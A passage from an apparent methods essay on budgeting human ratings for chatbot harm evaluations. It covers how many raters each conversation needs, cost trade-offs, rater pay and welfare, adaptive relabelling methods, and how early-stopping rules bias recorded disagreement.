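In these simulations, the degradation is random noise that affects every kind of item, so almost any handful of conversations will reveal it. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of item. Suppose model B misjudges only conversations that present self-harm as an academic question, and these make up 5% of the test set. Ten randomly chosen conversations would include none of them 60% of the time, however many people rated each one. With 100 conversations, the chance of including none is under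 1%. Pandita and colleagues call the choice of noise "an important piece of the puzzle" that they didn't explore. They also couldn't afford to check their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

Model A is also unrealistic because it reproduces the raters' label shares perfectly, whereas a team usually has to choose between two flawed models. Homan and colleagues present their simulator as a controlled comparison and don't claim that it captures real predictions.

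Resampling real ratings avoids having to assume a fitted distribution, but it adds no information about how other raters would label the item. If four of five people call a comment toxic, 100 draws from those five will give a share of about 80% with a standard error of 4 points. The five real ratings are compatible with a share among all raters of anywhere from 38% to 96%. A p-value calculated from the 100 draws leaves out nearly all of that uncertainty. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that drawing repeatedly from small pools is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings.

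Small pools also make model A look too good, because the same person can supply both the human rating and the model's output. With five raters per comment, this happens a fifth of the time at K = 1. If two different raters agree on 63.5% of comments, the resampled standard and model A agree on about 71%. Assuming that the noise replaces responses with random labels, this higher agreement would widen the accuracy gap at ε = 0.3 from 4.1 points to 6.2. The reported gap is 4.0 points in *Forest vs Tree* and 6.1 in the resampling study under S2, while the budget fell from 2,500 ratings to 500. Most of that drop is therefore probably an artefact. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, the p-values for DICES also came to resemble those for the toxicity data, and they suspect that the small number of raters is the cause in both cases.

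A team can replace the artificial noise with the differences between its own models. It can run both models on a large set of unrated conversations to measure how often and how far their predictions diverge, and whether the differences cluster in a few topics. Korn and Welty's simulator is open source, so the team could add that pattern to step 4 before buying any ratings. If most of the differences fall on a small share of conversations, the test set needs enough items to include dozens of those conversations, whatever value of K looks best under random noise.

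## Where another rating stops paying for itself

A team that sets its own budget has to decide when to stop buying ratings, as well as how to divide them among items. It should stop when the next rating would cost more than the error it removes, or when the same money would remove more error elsewhere, for example through a new item or better screening of raters.

Each new rating removes less error than the one before but always removes some, so choosing a stopping point requires putting a price on error. Suppose each unit of variance in an item's share costs the project V and each rating costs c. With K ratings per item, the combined cost is V · p(1 − p)/K + c · K, which is lowest at K = √[V · p(1 − p)/c]. Halving the price of a rating therefore raises the best K by about 40%, and error has to become four times as costly to justify twice as many raters.

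Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured diminishing returns on three dialogue datasets in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They set one person's label aside and predicted it from the other two people's labels. In IEMOCAP, adding the first of these labels reduced the log loss by 0.583, and adding the second reduced it by a further 0.221. The first label therefore multiplied the probability given to the correct answer by about 1.8 on average, and the second by about 1.25. In all three datasets, the second reduction was 32% to 38% as large as the first. But the first reduction ranged from 0.180 to 0.583, so the gain in one dataset is a poor guide to the gain in another, and harm ratings may differ again.

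Wen and colleagues also prove, for the related task of predicting the next utterance's labels, that the expected gain from another label is never negative if the predictive model is correct. A curve estimated from real data can still dip because the models behind it are imperfect, so a dip isn't a reason to stop collecting labels.

### The harm rate of a whole dataset

Suppose a project wants to know only the average share of people who would call its conversations harmful, and it collects K ratings for each of N conversations, using new raters each time. The variance of the estimated harm rate is then σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × K), where σ_b² is the variance of the true shares across conversations and σ_w² is the average variance between ratings of the same conversation.

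In the cost model of Sheng and colleagues, each item costs c₁ to obtain and c₂ per rating, so a budget B buys B/(c₁ + c₂K) items. Substituting this for N gives a variance of

(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) · (c₁ + c₂K) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that don't depend on K, one that grows with it (σ_b²c₂K) and one that shrinks (σ_w²c₁/K). The sum is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which happens at

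K = √[(c₁/c₂) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)]

The budget B doesn't affect this K, so a project with more money should buy more items and keep the same number of raters per item. The second ratio is A, the number of ratings at which reliability reaches one half. Pandita and colleagues' fit to DICES gives A = 8.83, so the best K is about 3 when an item costs as much as one rating and about 9 when it costs as much as ten. One rating per item is best when items are free.

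An item that takes a tester 20 minutes to create costs ten times as much as a two-minute rating at the same pay. Expert labels can add to that cost. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues had one safety expert label each conversation and a pool of five others verify the label. If each of the six spent two minutes and earned five times a crowd rater's pay, an otherwise free conversation would cost as much as 30 ratings, and the best K would be 16.

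Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades to decide how many people to interview in each village. The village corresponds to the item, because interviewers must travel there and list its households before interviewing anyone. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, take it from a 1977 textbook by Cochran. They write the variance ratio as (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ measures how alike people in the same village are. For a question about contraception in eight countries, the best number of women per village ranged from 13 in Jordan and Haiti to 47 in Togo, where visiting a village cost 52 times as much as an interview. Their table gives 9 interviews for a cost ratio of 10 and a ρ of 0.10, which is almost exactly the DICES value.

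Missing the best K by a little costs little. The table shows how much more a project would have to spend, compared with the best K, to measure the harm rate equally precisely under the DICES fit:

| Ratings per item (K) | Items are free | Item costs one rating | Item costs ten ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 187% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 36% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 92% | 31% | 0% |
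| 20 | 193% | 92% | 15% |
| 35 | 346% | 186% | 50% |

The usual five ratings per item are a reasonable choice here unless items are nearly free. A rough estimate of A is good enough. A small pilot might put A anywhere from 5 to 32, which would make the best K between 7 and 18 if each item costs as much as ten ratings. If the true A is 8.83, choosing 18 wastes only about 11% of the money. If people rate several items each, differences in their strictness add an error that depends on the number of people and hardly changes the best K.

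The money could also buy cheap automatic ratings. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) examines how to combine a cheap, weak rater with a smaller number of expensive human ratings that correct its errors. The best mix depends on the two prices and on how the weak rater's squared error compares with the variance of the human ratings. Disagreement between people limits the savings. Suppose the variance is 0.02 between items and 0.19 within them, close to the DICES fit. Even a model that predicted every item's true share exactly would have a squared error of 0.19 against one person's answer, only slightly better than the 0.21 from always predicting the average. If the model's ratings cost 1% as much as human ratings and items are free, the best mix saves only about 4% of the budget.

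### Scores for individual items

A project that has to score each conversation separately needs many more raters. Reliability is K/(K + A), so one more rating per item raises it by

A / [(K + A)(K + A + 1)]

For DICES, this gives:

| Ratings per item (K) | Reliability | Gain from one more rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.0045 |
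| 50 | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.0007 |

The two cases differ because a new item can replace another rating of an existing item when the goal is an average, but not when the goal is individual scores. Rating a new conversation helps estimate the harm rate and makes the sample more varied, but it gives almost no information about whether people object to the conversation about the barking dog.

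Extra raters also can't remove the part of the harm rate's error that comes from having only N conversations. Going from 10 raters to 20 on the same DICES conversations reduces the standard error of each conversation's share by 29%, but reduces the harm rate's standard error by only 13%. Doubling the number of conversations instead would reduce the harm rate's standard error by 29% and leave each conversation's share as uncertain as before.

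### What a rating costs

The median rating in DICES-350 took two minutes, including all the questions. At that rate, rating the 350 conversations takes 117 hours with 10 raters each and 1,435 hours with 123. The true total is probably higher, since a few very slow ratings usually pull the mean above the median.

Li and colleagues paid their PluriHarms raters $15 an hour through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting people to paid studies. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, the platform adds a fee of 42.857% of participants' pay for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. It requires at least $8 an hour and recommends $12. At $15 an hour, before any tax on the fee, the DICES-350 conversations would cost a company:

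| Ratings per item (K) | Hours of rating | Raters' pay | Pay plus company fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 117 | $1,750 | $2,500 |
| 35 | 408 | $6,125 | $8,750 |
| 123 | 1,435 | $21,525 | $30,750 |

Each rating costs about 71 cents, so adding one to each of the 350 conversations costs $250. Raising reliability by 0.01 therefore costs about $106 at K = 10, $240 at K = 20 and $1,000 at K = 50.

Shortening the rating form can be a better way to get more ratings than raising the budget. PluriHarms raters took a median of 65 minutes to score 150 prompts, answer about 60 survey questions and take a short break, so each score took at most 26 seconds on average. At the same pay and fee, each score would cost less than 16 cents. Prompts are probably quicker to read than the DICES conversations, but a project that needs only an overall verdict could still buy several times as many ratings by dropping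 most of the DICES questions.

Cutting raters' hourly pay is a riskier way to save money. Prolific cites research in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved the data, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Other research it cites suggests that low pay attracts a narrower range of people, and that the practical minimum is about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for 30-minute studies. Prolific benefits from this advice because it takes a percentage of what raters earn, but the concern about who takes part is reasonable.

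Suppose a budget covers 25 raters per item at $12 an hour or 20 at $15. For an evenly split item, the five extra raters lower the variance of the observed share from 0.0125 to 0.0100. A bias of 5 percentage points adds 0.0025 to the mean squared error, which cancels that reduction. If the lower pay shifts the observed share by more than 5 points, the smaller, better-paid sample is more accurate.

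### Recruitment, training and rater welfare

A project that pays every rater also pays for ratings it can't use. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of 123 raters, who would have cost $4,750 at the prices above. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 people for failing attention checks. Losses like these raise the price of a usable rating by 18% and 8%, respectively. Prolific lets researchers refuse payment for failed checks or exceptionally fast work, but only under specific conditions.

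Screening costs money too. Li and colleagues asked 202 people two literacy questions, which all of them passed, and 23 questions about their backgrounds. They then recruited the first 108 who came forward for the main study. Prolific charges nothing extra for selecting people by characteristics it already has on file or for providing a representative sample, but a project that screens people with its own questions must pay at least $0.14 to each person it turns away.

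Training is a cost per person, so it adds less to the cost of each rating when each person rates more items. A 90-minute practice session like the one Jafari and colleagues gave their psychiatrists would cost $32 per crowd rater. That adds $1.61 per rating if the person judges 20 items, but 9 cents if they judge 350. Long training is therefore cheaper with a small group of raters, but the harm rate then depends more on how strict those people happen to be.

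Rating conversations for harm can also distress the raters. Aroyo and colleagues warned people before they signed up that the conversations might be offensive, and let them quit at any time. At the median pace, finishing DICES-350 took about 12 hours of reading attempts to provoke a chatbot. Breaks, shorter sessions and access to support all cost money. Total exposure also grows with K, and going from 10 to 35 raters per conversation adds almost 300 hours. A project can weigh this exposure as well as the money, which means using fewer raters on distressing material than it would on financial grounds alone.

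### A budget for a moderation team

Suppose a moderation team is reviewing 500 replies that its company's chatbot often gives, and will withdraw any that more than 31% of users would call unsafe. The team expects the replies to divide people as the DICES conversations did, for which the fitted average share of "unsafe" ratings is also 31%. The workloads, staff costs and losses below are assumptions, and the pay and fee are the ones used above.

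Each rater works for an hour, with 50 minutes to rate 25 replies, 5 for instructions and 5 for a break. That costs $21.43 with the company fee. For each rater it keeps, the team also pays two people to fill in a five-minute screening questionnaire, which adds $3.57. One rating in ten is unusable, so the $25 total buys 22.5 usable ratings at $1.11 each, more than twice the 50 cents a rater earns for the two minutes each reply takes.

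| | K = 10 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 222 | 889 |
| Pay for rating sessions | $3,333 | $13,333 |
| Pay for screening | $556 | $2,222 |
| Platform fee | $1,667 | $6,667 |
| Staff time for instructions, form and analysis | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| On-call support for distressed raters | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $11,556 | $28,222 |

To choose K, the team also needs to know what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs $10 for every percentage point between a reply's true share and the 31% line. Withdrawing a reply that 21% of users object to would then cost $100. The true shares lie 12 points from the line on average. If the team treated all the replies alike, it would lose about 6 points per reply, counting correct decisions as zero. With K ratings per reply, the average loss falls to approximately

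6 × (1 − √[K/(K + A)]) points

The table adds this loss to the price of the ratings. It leaves out the $6,000 of fixed costs, which are the same for every K.

| Ratings per reply (K) | Average loss per reply | Cost of ratings | Ratings plus losses at $10 a point | Ratings plus losses at $100 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | $2,800 | $14,700 | $122,400 |
| 10 | 1.6 | $5,600 | $13,700 | $86,900 |
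| 20 | 1.0 | $11,100 | $16,100 | $61,200 |
| 40 | 0.6 | $22,200 | $25,100 | $50,700 |
| 80 | 0.3 | $44,400 | $46,000 | $59,700 |

At $10 a point, the best K is about 9. If mistakes cost ten times as much, because an unsafe reply might injure someone or lead to a court case, the best K rises to about 42. The cost of mistakes changes the best K far more than any plausible saving on wages would.

The fixed costs determine whether the study is worth running. If a mistake costs less than about $5 a point, the team would do better to skip the study and treat all the replies alike. Fixed costs shouldn't influence K, but they will if someone divides the total budget by the number of ratings and uses the result as the cost of another rating. At K = 10, that gives $2.31 instead of the correct $1.11, and the team would stop at about 5 raters instead of 9.

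At the higher stakes, the team should also consider other uses for the money. Going from 40 raters to 80 costs $22,200 and prevents only about $13,200 in losses. If the crowd is 10 points stricter than the chatbot's users, the team would withdraw replies that only 21% to 31% of users object to, which would cost about $64,000 even with unlimited ratings. Asking 40 actual users to judge 50 of the replies would measure the difference in strictness to within about 5 points. At $1.11 per rating, that would cost about $2,200, the same as adding four crowd ratings per reply.

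## Giving some items more raters than others

Giving every item ten ratings wastes money on items such as a soup recipe, whose majority label is nearly certain after three ratings. It also gives far too few ratings to the conversation about the barking dog, which needs about 67 to establish its majority label.

For label shares, the reduction in ratings from varying K, the number of raters per item, depends on the mix of items. A fixed total number of ratings gives the lowest average variance when K is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], so an item that half of people object to should get 3.6 times as many raters as one that 2% object to. In a dataset where 90 conversations draw objections from 2% of people and ten from 50%, this allocation reduces the ratings needed by 27%. Under the DICES fit, it reduces them by only about 2%, because people disagree to some degree about nearly every conversation.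 Both figures assume that the project knows the shares in advance, but in practice it has to guess them from the first few ratings.

### Picking the labels most likely to be wrong

Ipeirotis and colleagues compared ways of choosing which item to relabel next. Each item began with three simulated ratings, and each method then added two ratings at a time to the items it ranked highest.

Giving new ratings to the items with the highest entropy worked at first but eventually did worse than round-robin. If raters are right 60% of the time, the true label of an item with 600 votes to 400 is practically certain, yet its entropy stays high and it keeps getting more ratings. An item with three identical wrong ratings has low entropy, so it never gets another rating.

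A better score is the probability that the current majority label is wrong. If all population shares are equally likely before any votes, this probability is 6% after a 3–0 vote, 31% after 2–1 and almost zero after 600–400. A refined version accounts for how common each label is. By its formula, if 10% of items are harmful, an item with a 2–1 vote for "harmful" has only a 13% chance of being harmful.

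The researchers also trained ten models on the current labels and relabelled the items the models were least sure about. A wrong label tends to conflict with the labels of similar items, which makes the models less sure about that item. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a positive example above a negative one), averaged across eight datasets, with raters who were right 60% of the time.

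| How the next item was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | 0.770 |
| Label uncertainty | 0.789 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.823 |
| Both, allowing for how common each label is | 0.825 |

The combined methods beat round-robin on all eight datasets, while model uncertainty alone did worse than round-robin on one. The simulated raters were inaccurate and left many errors to find, so the gains are probably smaller with better raters. The simulations also gave every item a true label. Ipeirotis and colleagues left inherently uncertain labels for later work, such as whether a racy celebrity gossip site is for adults only.

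### The best use of one more rating

In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014) allow careful raters to disagree. Some share of the rater population would call each item harmful, and the item's true label is the one most raters would choose. In their example, three items have five ratings in total, and there is money for a sixth. Item 1 has two "harmful" ratings, item 2 has one "harmful" and one "not harmful" rating, and item 3 has one "harmful" rating.

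Item 1 can wait, because one more rating can't overturn its label. The choice between the other two depends on the unknown shares. If most people actually consider item 3 harmless, a second rating might expose the mistake. If most consider it harmful, a second rating can only do damage, by turning a correct label into a tie. No choice is best in every case, so the researchers start from an assumption about how likely each share is. If all shares are equally likely, the chances that the majority label is right are:

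| | Now | If the next rating is "harmful" | If it is "not harmful" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 (2–0) | 88% | 94% | 69% | 0 |
| Item 2 (1–1) | 50% | 69% | 69% | 19 points |
| Item 3 (1–0) | 75% | 88% | 50% | 0 |

Item 2 gets the rating. Items 1 and 3 both have an expected gain of zero, which doesn't determine which should come next. Planning all future ratings together would solve this, but the calculation is too large to carry out when there are many items. Chen and colleagues instead rank each item by the better of its two possible outcomes, which is a gain of 19 points for item 2, 13 for item 3 and 6 for item 1.

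The simulation covered 21 items with shares from 0% to 100%. With an average of five ratings per item, the method assigned fewer ratings to items near an even split than to moderately divided ones, such as those at 35% or 40%. The evenly split item got the most ratings only when the average was 50. This makes sense when the goal is a majority label, since a few ratings can't settle which label has the majority on an evenly split item. A team looking for divisive conversations would instead want more ratings on the items near an even split.

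The method reached 92.05% accuracy on 800 sentence pairs that Snow and colleagues collected, using an average of four ratings per pair. A majority vote of all ten ratings reached 89.7%. Part of the improvement came from estimating each worker's reliability, because the version without those estimates did much worse.

### Another rating or a new item

*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores rated and unrated items on the same scale and collects the next ratings for the lowest-scoring items. An item's score is a weighted average of the probabilities assigned to its current label by a model, by the item's raters, and by a uniform guess over all labels, with more weight on more reliable raters. An unrated item's score uses only the model's prediction and the uniform guess. If the raters and a confident model agree on every rated item, the method collects ratings only for unrated items.

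Goh and Mueller tested whether relabelling is worthwhile by simulating raters who labelled robot sensor readings with one of four directions, starting with 500 rated examples and 1,500 unrated ones. At every error rate, models trained with relabelling allowed were at least as accurate as those trained only on new examples, and the researchers call relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. This contradicts Lin and colleagues, who had usually found single ratings better. However, the two strategies used different scores to choose examples, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

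The 20% threshold doesn't apply to harm ratings. Two raters who are each wrong 20% of the time disagree on about 35% of these four-label examples. Under the DICES fit, two raters disagree about "unsafe" 39% of the time, but much of that disagreement probably reflects differences of opinion, which relabelling won't correct. ActiveLab also gives low priority to items that many raters have already disagreed about, because one more rating would hardly improve their label.

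### When the method removes the disagreement

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, cancel planned ratings that would probably disagree with the majority. They predict disagreement from the image, the rater's record and how long the rater has been working. They cancel a rating only if the item already has at least three ratings and most of them agree. In a simulation on about a million real ratings of street images, this removed over 35% of repeat ratings and preserved more than 99.9% of majority labels.

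That is an impressive reduction in ratings for questions like "Is the object in the crop a human being?", but for harm ratings the method would remove evidence of disagreement. Suppose 20% of people object to a joke, and the method cancels 60% of their ratings and 10% of everyone else's. The recorded share of objectors falls to 10%, and planning more ratings would not correct it. Because the prediction uses each rater's record, someone who regularly holds a minority view could lose most of their work. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing answers may contain useful information, but they measure success against the majority vote.

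In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) use 20% of the budget to recheck suspicious labels, and argue that asking the same annotator again is equivalent to asking several annotators. Asking again may catch slips, but someone who considers the dog conversation harmful will probably say so again, so we learn little about what other people think.

Some methods aim to capture the label distribution. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and used the predicted disagreement to choose items. The model matched the predictions and uncertainty estimates of one trained on the full data while saving 70% of the annotation budget. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* also chooses which annotators to ask, partly to avoid excluding minority voices through majority labels. Both approaches are designed for training models.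 Deliberately asking people with unusual views would distort the raw label shares, as over-recruiting a group does.

A simpler option is to set K according to each item's purpose. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 950 evaluation items got three ratings each and another 3,800 items got one. Since K didn't depend on the early ratings, this plan doesn't bias the shares, although the items with one rating can't show disagreement.

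### Stopping when three raters agree

A common way to save money is to collect three ratings per item and stop if they agree. If a fraction p of people find an item harmful, the chance of stopping is p³ + (1 − p)³. For an item that 20% of people find harmful, rating therefore stops 52% of the time, and the project records the item as free of disagreement. At 10%, this happens 73% of the time.

The table assumes that the project collects three ratings per item and, if they disagree, collects seven more and uses all ten. Disagreement rates include the correction for small samples. This rule works well for majority labels on lopsided items. The 20% item, for example, stops with the wrong label only 0.8% of the time. However, the rule badly distorts label distributions.

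| True "harmful" share | Stops after three | Average recorded share | True disagreement rate | Average recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 52% | 13% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 37% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The bias arises even though each rating is honest and raters are drawn at random. If a sample happens to miss the minority, the item gets no more ratings, but if the sample overstates the minority, the item gets more ratings that can correct the error.

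### Two rounds with a random check

A project can keep most of the saving and remove this bias from its dataset-wide figures:

1. Collect three ratings of every item.
2. Collect seven more for every item on which the three disagree.
3. Choose 20% of the unanimous items at random and collect seven more for those too.
4. In dataset-wide figures, count each split item once and each sampled unanimous item five times. Leave out the other unanimous items, which the sampled ones represent.

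Suppose that in a set of 1,000 conversations, 600 would each draw objections from 2% of people, 300 from 20%, and 100 from 50%. On average, first-round raters disagree on 254 conversations and agree on the other 746, which include about 156 of the 300 in the 20% group. The second round covers the 254 and a random 149 of the 746. The two rounds use about 5,800 ratings in total, instead of 10,000.

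With ten ratings each, about 295 of the 1,000 conversations would have at least two raters on each side. The agree-and-stop rule finds only about 200 of them. The random check finds about 19 more, and counting each of those five times accounts for the missing 95, with a standard error of about 18. A 5% check would need fewer ratings but raise the standard error to about 40. Either check estimates how many contested conversations the rule missed, but identifies only those it samples.

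The first round is enough to estimate the average disagreement rate. When three ratings split, two of their three pairs disagree, so the average is two-thirds of the share of split items, or 0.17 here. This estimate is unbiased and slightly more precise than the weighted estimate. The agree-and-stop rule would have given 0.10.

The second-round raters need to come from the same pool as the first, and they shouldn't know which items the first raters disagreed on. If the new raters are stricter, it will seem that raters disagree more about the initially unanimous items than they really do.

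Weights don't correct the scores of individual items. If 20% of raters would call an item "unsafe" and its first-round ratings split, its average over all ten ratings is expected to be 26%. Using only the seven new ratings removes this bias but raises the typical error from 13 points to 15. For items whose first three ratings include no "unsafe", shrinkage is better than recording zero, and under the DICES fit it gives an estimate of 23%. Stopping early doesn't bias that estimate if the fit is right, but the project should fit the average and A to first-round ratings, because the stopping rule hasn't affected them.

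### Stopping at a chosen precision

A project that needs every item's share to a similar precision can recompute the 95% Wilson interval after each rating and stop adding raters once the interval is narrow enough. For a half-width of 20 points, meaning an interval no more than 40 points wide, a unanimous item needs 6 ratings, an item with one dissenter needs 10, and an evenly divided one needs 21.

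This rule introduces its own bias. The interval is narrowest when the observed share is near 0% or 100%, so the project tends to stop when the sample happens to be lopsided. If 20% of people find an item harmful, rating stops after six unanimous "not harmful" ratings 26% of the time. The item's recorded share averages about 16% rather than 20%, after an average of 12 ratings. Requiring a half-width of 10 points reduces the bias, because a unanimous item then needs 16 ratings, and the 20% item gets 16 straight "not harmful" ratings only 3% of the time. But an evenly split item then needs 93 ratings.

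Recording each item's interval alongside its share of "harmful" ratings also helps, since six unanimous "not harmful" ratings give an interval of 0% to 39%. For dataset-wide averages, the project can continue to 21 ratings on a random sample of the items whose rating stopped early, and weight those items as in the two-round design.
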